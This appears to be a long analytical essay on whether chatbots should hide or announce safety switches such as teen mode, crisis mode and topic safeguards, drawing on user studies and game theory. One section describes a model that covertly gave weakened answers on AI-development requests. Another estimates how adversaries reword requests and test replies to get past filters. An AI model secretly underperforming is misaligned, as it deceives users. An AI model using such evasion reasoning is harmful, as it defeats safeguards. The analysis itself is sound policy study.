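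The gap between chatbots with and without the prompt also depended on how the simulated teenager behaved. Without the prompt, chatbots failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. With the prompt, the difference was 1.6 points. A test that used only teenagers who accept help would therefore underestimate how different the two conditions can look.

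To test the real mode, testers would need pairs of accounts with similar histories, one confirmed in teen mode and the other in adult mode, and would have to send both the same prompts on the same days. Some of the adult accounts should have the sensitive-content setting turned on, to show how much of the difference comes from that setting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 33% versus 23% in the share of replies that include a helpline, testers would need about 315 independent replies from each group. Only 201 of Common Sense Media's prompts called for a crisis resource, so testers would need a longer list.

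## Whether hiding the switch makes evasion harder

Companies have one serious reason to keep a switch silent, which is that silence can make a filter harder to evade. People learn to get round a filter by trial and error, which works only if they can see how each attempt turned out. A refusal or a notice shows that an attempt failed. Someone who gets an ordinary-looking reply and doesn't know that a filter has weakened it can't learn from the attempt.

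Suppose an adversary keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each version has a 5% chance of getting past the filter. The adversary needs 20 attempts on average to succeed. If the chatbot announces every block, the adversary knows at once which attempt worked. If it gives subtly weakened answers instead, about one reply in 20 is full-strength, and the adversary can't tell which one.

The adversary can still test the replies. Suppose 90% of full-strength replies and 20% of weakened ones pass a test. If a reply has a 5% chance of being full-strength before testing, one pass raises that to 19%, a second independent pass to 52%, and a third to 83%. Hiding the switch therefore makes evasion slower and more work, by an amount that depends on the time and effort each test takes.

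Hiding the switch can also benefit innocent users. People will probe a visible filter until they find a gap, so the company has to block many harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. If the filter is hidden, the company can block fewer of them. Anthropic used this argument to defend a policy in June 2026 and abandoned the policy within days.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on both models, describes classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in the app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

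The first version of the card also described a safeguard, invisible to users, for requests about frontier AI development, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively. Anthropic would weaken the answers by changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

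Anthropic stated in the original card that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model, and confirmed in the revised card that the first version modified Claude's capabilities as it ran. A Fable 5 user who checked the metadata, as ChatGPT users had done to expose the safety router, would therefore probably have found only Fable 5. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also wrote that a less capable model would take over.

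Engadget's account also suggests that researchers detected the safeguard in use. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the outcry to a statement on page 13 of the system card. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, so the episode doesn't measure how hard it was to detect.

Given more time, the affected organizations might have noticed. If 0.1% of organizations sent all the affected traffic, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the replies they received, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average. Early prototypes also made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which users might have seen. Anthropic reports that the launched version didn't increase the model's apparent distress, but that doesn't show whether users could have noticed weaker answers.

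The hidden version lasted less than 48 hours, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible safeguards can be narrower, it said, and this had let it launch quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

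Anthropic said it reversed course because users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. It did not say that hiding the safeguard had failed to stop anyone. The reversal is therefore evidence of what Anthropic thought it owed its users, or how it thought the outcry might harm it, not of whether concealment works. The concealment was also only partial, since anyone who read the card knew the safeguard existed and could suspect a weak answer about chip design.

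### False positives after the change

Anthropic's explanation implies that the visible version would block more harmless requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a false-positive rate for this safeguard before or after the change. If Anthropic's traffic estimate was right, the hidden version wrongly weakened at most three replies in 10,000.

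The other safeguards, which were visible from the start, blocked many harmless requests. In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned them to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from the same post that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 completed those attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the test, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

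Comparing these figures with 0.03% doesn't show the effect of visibility, because the visible safeguards covered different topics and a session can contain many requests. The Terminal-Bench result also probably predates the reversal, since Anthropic doesn't mention it in its list of corrections to the card.

The biology safeguard gives better evidence because it stayed visible while Anthropic narrowed it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. If the new version let through only requests Anthropic considers acceptable, about 85% or more of the earlier switches were false alarms.

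A visible safeguard can therefore become much narrower, though this one took about two months. That weakens the case for hiding a filter permanently. Hiding it may let a company launch a narrow filter sooner, but the company could reveal the filter once it is robust.

### How people adapt to a known rule

The standard theory of this problem treats it as a game. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player called Jury designs a classifier and a player called Contestant responds to it. Contestant can change the information Jury sees, at a cost, to get a better result. Jury wants to classify people as they were before any changes.

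Jury can't stop people from adapting, but can allow for it. If applicants can raise a test score by up to 20 points through coaching that teaches them nothing, Jury can set the pass mark 20 points higher. The applicants who deserved to pass will get the coaching and pass, and the others will fall short. This works only if Jury knows how much applicants can raise their scores and applicants know the pass mark.

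Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when Jury keeps the rule secret and people have to guess it from other people's results. Let f be the rule and g the users' guess about it. Let err(f, g) be the share of users whom f misclassifies when they adapt to g. The price of opacity is then

err(f, g) − err(f, f)

If it is positive, the decision-maker makes more mistakes by hiding the rule than by publishing it.

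A hypothetical service unlocks adult answers for accounts that score high enough on signs of adulthood. Adults naturally score 40 or more, and minors score less. Anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points, and will if they think it will unlock the answers. Of every 100 users, 30 are adults spread evenly between 40 and 60, and 20 are minors between 30 and 40. The rest score too high or too low for the rule to matter.

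| Actual pass mark | Mark users believe in | Adults wrongly refused | Minors wrongly admitted | Total errors per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 (published) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 58 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 | 62 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 (published) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 48 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

With a published mark of 60, every adult who needs extra points gets them, and no minor can reach the mark. If users believe the mark is 58, the adults below 58 raise their scores to exactly 58 and fail. The adults between 58 and 60 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. Only three users in 100 have natural scores in that gap, but the mistake changes the result for 30. Guessing too high changes fewer results, because only the adults between 40 and 42 give up.

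Hiding the rule helps in the last row because the rule was bad. Its mark of 50 doesn't allow for the 20 points users can add, so publishing it lets in 20 minors. Keeping it secret stops them but wrongly refuses 15 adults, for a net gain of five.

Ghalme and colleagues proved a general condition that separates these cases. Hiding the rule must increase errors if the share of users whose result changes is more than twice the error rate under the published rule. Each changed result either creates a mistake or corrects one, and hiding the rule can't correct more mistakes than the published rule made. With a mark of 60, the published rule made no mistakes, so all 30 changes created mistakes. With a mark of 50, 35 results changed, which is below the threshold of 40, so hiding the rule could reduce errors.

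They also proved that keeping a given rule secret, rather than publishing it, can change a result only from acceptance to refusal. The price of opacity understates this advantage of concealment, because it counts a refused adult and an admitted minor as equally bad. A company that considers an admitted minor ten times worse would prefer the last row of the table to the one above it. It would do better still by publishing a mark of 60, if it knew how far users could raise their scores.

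### How large the price of opacity can be

Ghalme and colleagues used simulations to measure how keeping the rule secret affects the error rate. In the simplest simulation, users' natural scores followed a bell curve and each user guessed the rule from a sample of other people's results. With very small samples, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the error rate. The increase levelled off at about 30 points with samples of around 100, even though users' guesses were almost right by then. In other populations, such as one whose scores came from a mixture of two bell curves, secrecy reduced errors.

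They also used 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants changing details such as their available credit. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants saw few other results, and by about four when each saw 4,096. When applicants had little information, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded under a published one. People with few connections on the site did worst, since they had fewer results to learn from.

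The disadvantage of hiding the rule disappears if the company can predict what users will believe about it, because the company can then choose a rule that allows for their mistakes. The company is unlikely to predict this for a chatbot with many millions of users, who will have very different theories about why it refused them.

The model differs from a chatbot in two other ways. Its users adapt only once, while chatbot users can try again after each refusal, so persistent users will correct their guesses and casual ones may not. In the model, everyone also knows there is a rule. A real user who has never heard of age prediction won't adapt to it, so the company can use a simple classifier. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of their safeguards, so neither can count on users' ignorance for long.

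### What happened when Instagram restricted tags

The best-known field evidence comes from Instagram, which stopped returning results for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. The restriction was visible to anyone who searched for a blocked tag. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how users responded.

Users began to misspell the restricted tags in increasingly complex ways. Communities that used the altered tags showed 15–30% more participation and support. Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), adds that posts with altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community.

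Users probably altered the tags because of the restrictions, since misspelling a blocked tag has few other advantages. But the study had no comparable group of users without restrictions, so it can't show that the restrictions increased the amount of harmful content, despite the headline of the university's summary.

The people who kept posting may already have been the most committed. Suppose 20 of 100 users write about self-harm in half of their posts, and the other 80 do so in 5%. If all post equally often, self-harm appears in 14% of posts. If the restriction drives away the 80 and the 20 move to an altered tag, self-harm will appear in 50% of posts there. The altered tag will look more dangerous than the original, although nobody has posted more about self-harm and the total number of self-harm posts has fallen.

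Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), an essay by a researcher who studies these communities, reports that users later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. This would make their posts harder to find, both for moderators and for anyone who wanted to offer help.

These findings support the first step in the argument for concealment, because users who could see a restriction worked around it. They don't support the second step, that users would have adapted less if Instagram had hidden the restriction, because neither study compares a visible restriction with a hidden one. Even a hidden restriction would have given users some feedback, since people who post for an audience may notice when that audience shrinks.

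### A teenager who wants adult answers

Hiding the switch does little to stop a teenager who wants adult answers, because the simplest way to get them is to register as an adult, which requires no knowledge of what triggers the switch. Age prediction is supposed to catch this, but it failed to in Common Sense Media's tests. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues' game, giving a false birth date takes almost no effort and can gain a teenager a lot, so a rule that relies on birth dates can't separate teenagers from adults, whether or not it is secret.

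A teenager who gave their real age knows why teen mode applies. Hiding the mode from them would not keep anything secret, and they would still see the refusals.

Hiding the switch could matter more for teenagers whom the software identifies by their behaviour. But a company can disclose the result while hiding how much weight it gives each signal, as OpenAI already does for many users. A notice that teen mode is on shows that the prediction has changed, but not which behaviour changed it.

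The feedback from such notices is also slow. If the age category took two weeks to respond to each change of habit, the ten tests for a trigger in the earlier example would take 20 weeks. Teenagers could speed this up by sharing their results, much as Ghalme and colleagues' simulated borrowers learned from one another, but few would bother when they could open another account or use a different chatbot.

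The notice helps a misclassified adult far more. Dana can leave teen mode by proving her age, but only if she knows that teen mode is the problem. Without a notice, she might spend weeks rewording her requests, like the adults in the example who raised their scores to the wrong mark.

### A person in distress who wants to keep talking

Someone in distress may want to keep talking to the chatbot they are used to, with no wish to defeat a safeguard. If it becomes stiff or repeats a helpline number whenever they mention suicide, they could learn to avoid the subject without knowing that crisis mode exists, because they can see from the replies which messages trigger the change.

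A company can't remove this feedback without removing the help, since a helpline number works only if the person sees it. The company can hide only the explanation, such as the fact that another model wrote the reply. Labeling every switched message could teach people to avoid certain words a little faster, but no evidence here shows how large that effect is.

If people do learn to avoid the subject, the harm is greater than with most filters, because a detector that relies on what people write will miss those who have stopped writing about their distress. In the later Instagram research, users similarly dropped the textual clues that had made their posts easy to find.

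A better approach is to give people less reason to avoid detection. In Hardt and colleagues' game, people change their behaviour only when the benefit exceeds the cost. If crisis mode ends the conversation or makes the chatbot much less responsive, someone who wants company has a strong reason to hide their distress. If it offers help and otherwise lets the conversation continue, they have much less to gain by hiding their distress. Chancellor similarly suggested that Instagram leave the tags searchable but show links to organizations that could help.

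### A determined adversary

Hiding the switch is most likely to work against people trying to extract dangerous or restricted help, because they will look for feedback and use it. But they are also the most able to replace the feedback the company withholds. They can open several accounts, compare the replies with those of other models, and run tests like the laboratory methods described earlier. The earlier bound also implies that an effective safeguard will always leave some difference in the replies for them to find.

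How long this takes depends on how easily they can judge a reply. If they ask for faster code, they can measure its speed within minutes. If they ask how to train a large model, they may learn that the advice was poor only after an expensive training run, and even then may blame their own data or equipment. Requests about frontier AI development include both kinds. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimize their chips, and chip designers usually measure performance carefully.

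Hidden weakening may therefore delay a capable adversary by weeks on some requests and hardly at all on others. A delay of weeks could be valuable to an organization trying to slow a rival or gain time to build a stronger filter. It would matter much less for information that is dangerous as soon as one person obtains it.

Concealment works best on the same requests where a false positive does the most harm. If an adversary can't tell a weakened answer from a good one without an expensive training run, neither can an academic whose request triggered the filter by mistake. The academic has less reason to suspect the answer and probably less money to repeat the experiment. If the block had been visible, they would have switched to another tool the same day.

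## What hidden switches do to trust and to seeking help

If Dana learned that ChatGPT had kept her in teen mode for weeks without telling her, she might stop believing what OpenAI says about its product. She might also doubt the worksheets ChatGPT wrote, or decide never to tell it anything personal again. People can have one of these reactions without the others. Dana could think OpenAI is dishonest but keep using the worksheets because she can check them herself. Someone in distress could trust both OpenAI and ChatGPT's answers but still hide suicidal thoughts for fear that a stranger will call the police. Most research covers only one of these reactions, and some of it measures only whether people liked a reply.

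### Anger over rerouting and the loss of GPT-4o

The largest record of users' reactions comes from #keep4o, a campaign by ChatGPT users to keep the model GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Between those dates, users exposed the safety router.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts on X. Wu used a language model to sort the 57,419 that were clear enough to interpret. The most common theme, in 15% of posts, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it. About 22% of posts demanded that the company disclose, explain or take responsibility for its changes, and 20% asked for continued access to GPT-4o. About 10% objected to interventions such as routing and new safety restrictions.

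These posts show what angry users complained about, but they can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users lost trust. The average account wrote ten posts, and people who didn't mind the changes had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu has reported only preliminary checks of how the posts were sorted, based on 200 posts and one human coder.

Users may have objected more to losing GPT-4o than to the secrecy of the switch. Posting peaked around February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model with about two weeks' public notice. Among the posts that opposed interventions such as routing, 39% argued that the alternatives were not equivalent, 30% valued GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, and only 15% appealed to users' rights. Labeling every rerouted reply would not have satisfied users who simply preferred GPT-4o.

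*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign, when everyone could see that GPT-4o had gone. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for practical tasks. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 used the language of rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice showed no clear difference from other posts in their use of the language of grief and betrayal.

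These posts came from 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could account for much of the gap. But the pattern suggests that people resent an imposed change even when the company is open about it. A silent switch is also imposed, and users can't object to it until they discover it.

Telling users about a switch without giving them a choice might therefore do little for their trust in the company. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who complained that ChatGPT ignored their choice of model and then lectured them. This user already knew about the switch and wanted to stop it.

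Users could also be wrong about what they had lost. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold or soulless, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of three OpenAI models, found that the models' approach to safety had changed while their empathy had not. Users may have experienced extra caution as a lack of warmth. An explanation could correct that mistake, though users might still dislike the caution.

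### When the tone changes during a conversation

Interviews show more closely what a switch does to someone who relies on a chatbot for support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. The questions covered open refusals and "soft" ones, in which the chatbot keeps talking but steers the conversation elsewhere.

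One woman felt shame when a chatbot told her she had raised something inappropriate. She still preferred open refusals, because she could tell that something she had said had triggered them. She called soft refusals "camouflaged" and said they polluted the voice that was supposed to support her. Once she knows that some of the sympathetic sentences are boilerplate, she has reason to distrust the others.

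Another user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and worried about what "they" would do with his information. He felt watched even though no notice had told him that software had flagged his message. Hiding a switch may not prevent that feeling, because the change in the chatbot's reply can cause it.

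The survey results were less negative than these accounts. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the refusal scenarios 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. Both groups expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). One interviewee was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice had been right. Anger at the time is therefore a poor measure of whether a switch helped. However, only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such refusals, and Tang and colleagues drew most of their scenarios from online complaints.

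Users can stay wary of a platform after it changes their chatbot. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a user of the companion app Kindroid described spending a stressful week trying to recover a companion after an update, and being constantly wary since then that the platform might remove the companion. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt, scripted referral can feel like rejection to someone in severe distress and may increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

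### How suspicion reaches people who were never restricted

Social media companies were hiding restrictions from users long before chatbot companies were. Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, defines shadowbanning as moderation penalties that the people affected can't detect. For example, a platform may leave a post up but show it to fewer people. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* quotes a Meta patent that describes showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author doesn't realise it's blocked. According to the article, Meta said that its patents don't necessarily cover technology it uses.

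A platform can hide such a measure better than a chatbot company can hide teen mode, because the user who posted sees no change on their own screen. The only sign is that fewer people respond, which also happens when a post is dull.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022) asked Americans about their experience of moderation. Of the 1,006 social media users surveyed, 9.2% reported that a platform had shadowbanned them, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2022). MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* specifies that they believed this had happened in the past year. A survey can't check these beliefs against the platforms' records, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

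If platforms had secretly restricted 2% of users and half of them had noticed, only 1% of all users would have been right to believe they were restricted. The other 8.2 of the 9.2 percentage points, or 89% of those who believed it, would be users no platform had restricted. Another 1% of all users would have lost part of their audience without suspecting it. Secrecy can therefore produce both false suspicion and unnoticed restriction in the same population.

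When companies don't give a reason, people come up with their own. The researcher behind the survey also interviewed two dozen people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them or who worked with such people, according to an article extracted in The Living Library. Interviewees often felt targeted and isolated. Users who believed they had been shadowbanned most often blamed their political beliefs or their views on social issues. The Claude users who blamed Mythos similarly guessed at a motive after noticing a change.

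Denials often fail to end users' suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* describes a cycle in which users accuse a platform, the platform issues a carefully worded denial, and the users accuse it of gaslighting. The usual explanations, according to Inforrm, are technical glitches, unengaging posts and chance. Yet most platforms admit to reducing the visibility of some content, which is what many people now mean by shadowbanning. A company can therefore truthfully deny shadowbanning by its own definition while doing what users mean by the word. A chatbot company could cause the same confusion by truthfully denying that it had changed the model when it had changed the instructions.

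People with AI companions report something similar. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found reports of "personality drift" within a single model version in 22% of discussions about models. Some of these users may have noticed a real change, while others may have noticed ordinary variation.

The discovery of one hidden switch can make all users more suspicious of refusals. Given the earlier likelihood ratio of 4.5 for a refusal, a user who starts with a 0.1% estimate of being in teen mode should raise it to about 0.5% after one refusal. If news about hidden switches has led the same user to start at 5%, the same refusal raises the estimate to 19%, although nothing about their account has changed. A denial from the company doesn't lower that estimate if the company would issue it whether or not the mode was on.

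Reliable notices would lower that probability. If the company notified 99% of the users it switched, and this user had received no notice, the probability would fall from 19% to about 0.2%. Notices can therefore reassure people who never get one, but only if users believe that the company sends them reliably. In *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, Thakur reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology recommended a weaker measure for social media. It wanted companies to publish all the circumstances in which they moderate a user's content without informing them. That would narrow the possible explanations, but users still wouldn't know which one applied to them.

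### What explanations changed in experiments

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation makes a refusal easier to accept. The study randomly assigned 599 people to a chatbot that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some participants saw a refusal with no explanation, while others were told that the chatbot had too little information or had found conflicting information. Each person rated 18 replies, including correct answers and deliberately false ones.

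Explanations made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. If the result carries over to safety modes, an explanation might make users less unhappy about an occasional rerouted message but do little for Dana the tenth time ChatGPT refused a love scene. Even with explanations, participants who saw occasional refusals were slightly less satisfied overall than those whose chatbot never refused.

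Open refusals also didn't lead participants to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate than those of a chatbot that always answered. Nahar and colleagues had thought that people might see a chatbot that sometimes refuses as more careful, and so trust its answers more. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a company gains credibility by announcing its restrictions. But the refusals concerned missing knowledge, and people may react differently to an explanation about themselves, such as "we think you may be under 18".

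The most direct experimental evidence in favour of concealment comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 people each rated eight prepared replies ranging from a full answer to a flat refusal. Among the replies that gave less than a full answer, participants preferred a vague, general one that never mentioned a refusal, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. It made almost no difference whether the user's motive in the scenario was harmless or harmful.

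This result shows how people feel about a disguised restriction before they discover it. Zheng and colleagues collected ratings immediately after each reply, and participants didn't have to act on the advice and didn't learn later that the vagueness was deliberate. If people rated a hidden restriction 5 out of 7 before discovering it and 2 afterwards, and rated an open one 4, the hidden restriction would have a lower average rating once more than a third of them had discovered it.

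Users can like a reply without trusting it. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones but more satisfying than refusals. A company that chose between open and hidden modes based on how users rate replies could therefore pick the mode they like more, even though it informs them less.

### What a notice might stop people from saying

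A notice can do harm, especially if it tells someone that software has classified them as suicidal. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used chatbots for emotional support and had reported a recent mental health concern, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. About 21% had turned to a chatbot partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was afraid that nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they were admitted to hospital. To someone in that position, a message saying that the chatbot has detected a crisis could look like the first step towards the outcome they feared.

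Fear of being judged is also common. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third of them had chosen it because they feared a person would judge them. A label that appears right after a disclosure could make such users feel judged anyway. A professional in Tang and colleagues' interviews thought that someone who already felt hopeless might take a refusal to mean that even the AI didn't want to help.

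People may then stop disclosing or go elsewhere. Another professional said that after she reported a risk of suicide, some clients told her they would say nothing more in case she called the police again. One of the chatbot users switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. Wu found that only 2% of #keep4o posts were mainly about alternatives, but people who had already left had less reason to post.

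None of this evidence isolates the effect of a notice. The therapist's clients objected to the police, and the user who moved to Gemini objected to a refusal. They would have seen those consequences even without an explanation. To measure the harm of the notice alone, researchers would need to give everyone the same crisis response, tell only a random half that software had triggered it, and compare what both groups later disclosed. No study described here did that, and none measured how adults feel when a chatbot classes them as children.

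The timing of a notice may matter more than whether there is one. A therapist in Tang and colleagues' study tells all her patients from the start that she must act if she becomes seriously worried that they will kill themselves. Patients can then decide what to say, and the rule doesn't single anyone out. The users and professionals interviewed also wanted chatbots to explain their limits early. This might still make some people hold back, but the interviews can't show how many.

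Not telling users about the alert rule would add disclosures only from people who would have held back if they had known about it. Those disclosures may save a life when the alert brings help. But people at risk say they want to know. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study rated the importance of openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5, above emotional warmth at 3.99. Users who first learn of the rule when a worried relative calls may also tell the chatbot nothing next time.

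An average trust score could hide this harm. If 1,000 people each received a notice about one message flagged by the hypothetical detector described earlier, about 43 would have shown signs of suicidal thoughts. Any survey of how the notice affected trust would mostly reflect the answers of the others. The notice could raise the average score and still cause several of the 43 to stop talking about suicide.

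### Whether people act on a referral

Even people who trust a chatbot may not use the help it recommends. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 60% of the 53 participants said they were often or always likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis, but only three said the same of a helpline. More than half had never tried a helpline. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots in crises, so the survey overstates the gap for the wider public, but these are the people most likely to encounter crisis mode.

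In Varadarajan and colleagues' study, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and most approved of such suggestions. But those suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.86, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a moderate harm. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone the participant trusted.

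That second result doesn't prove that the suggestion worked. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has already mentioned one, and that person also has somebody to call. All the answers also relied on memories of the past year. But the results show why approval of a referral, which might reflect trust in the chatbot, can't be used as evidence that people sought help.

Participants at the highest risk had the weakest preference for being given resources or handed over to a person. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who said they were thinking about suicide. Three replies offered resources or a connection to a person, and three continued the conversation with the chatbot. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive scores favour resources or a handover, participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30. Those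 with such thoughts averaged 0.54, and those with at least two signs of high risk averaged 0.07, or almost no preference. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources.

If crisis mode drives people away, some will have nobody else to talk to. About 16% of participants said that AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had thought about suicide in the past year. Others use a chatbot as a step towards human help. Many of Ajmani and colleagues' participants contacted a friend or took another positive step afterwards. A silent switch that makes the chatbot colder, or an alarming notice, could interrupt that process. The carer who fears going into hospital needs to know what might happen if she calls a helpline and who could look after her husband. Neither a hidden mode nor a "crisis support" label would give her that information.

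## What users are told now, and what a notice can leave out

A company that tells users about a switch still has to choose how much to tell them. OpenAI could tell Dana the information in any line of the table below without adding the information in the next.

| What the notice reveals | What OpenAI might tell Dana |
|---|---|
| The mode exists | ChatGPT has a teen mode and estimates users' ages |
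| It applies to the account | Your account has been in teen mode since Tuesday |
| It affected a reply | Teen mode changed this answer |
| The broad reason | Your activity didn't show us that you are an adult |
| The exact trigger | Thirty chats about schoolwork and your after-school hours moved your score past our limit |

A teenager could learn which habits to change only from the last line. So a company can tell Dana what happened to her account, and roughly why, without publishing its classifier.

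### Notices about the account

People rarely check their age category in ChatGPT's settings unless they already suspect something. OpenAI now sends an email and an in-app prompt, which reach people who suspect nothing, but it promises these only when an updated prediction moves an account out of the adult version. An adult whose new account starts in teen mode may still have to find the age category in the settings.

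Google announced a similar policy in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025). It would notify users by email and inside its products when it estimated that they were under 18. The notices explain which settings have changed and how adults can verify their age. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Age Verification* (2025) reproduces a user's screenshot of one, in which Google said it had changed some settings "because we couldn't confirm you're an adult". That wording fits both a user the software classifies as a child and one it has little data on, and it doesn't reveal the score.

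It is less clear what Google tells people who use its chatbot, Gemini. Brooks mentions YouTube, Maps, Google Play and advertising, but not Gemini. CityNews' *Google to begin using age assurance tech to identify underage accounts* (2026), which covers the system's extension to Canada, doesn't mention Gemini either. An adult who received the email might not know whether to expect different answers from Gemini.

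Meta applies its teen protections for AI to people it suspects are teens, even if they say they are adults, according to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). In January 2026, it announced that it would temporarily stop these users from talking to its AI characters. They could still use its general assistant, with teen protections on. Neither this announcement nor Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) mentions notifying the person whose account has been moved to teen protections. Meta does send parents notifications explaining how to check a teen's age.

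Meta may send notices it hasn't publicly described. If it sends none, a misclassified adult who had talked to the characters would notice they were gone, but one who used only the assistant might see only a few cautious answers. Character.AI's restriction is harder to miss, whatever explanation the company gives. The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, so an adult it misclassifies loses the main feature.

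### Notices about a single reply

Anthropic gives the most detailed notices of this kind. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* covers two models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, whose flagged requests can go to a less capable model. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Anthropic also publishes the categories that can cause a switch, including cybersecurity and biology. These notices cover possible misuse but not a user's age or distress.

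The user still doesn't learn the exact trigger, and may look for it in the wrong place. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, search results and files. A biologist could keep rewording a question when the cause was an attached paper. Anthropic could say that a file caused the switch without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to the weaker model. Many of the people angry about ChatGPT's rerouting had wanted this kind of choice as well as a notice.

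OpenAI promised to notify Codex users when it reroutes their requests, and it gave them a command for reporting false positives from inside the program.

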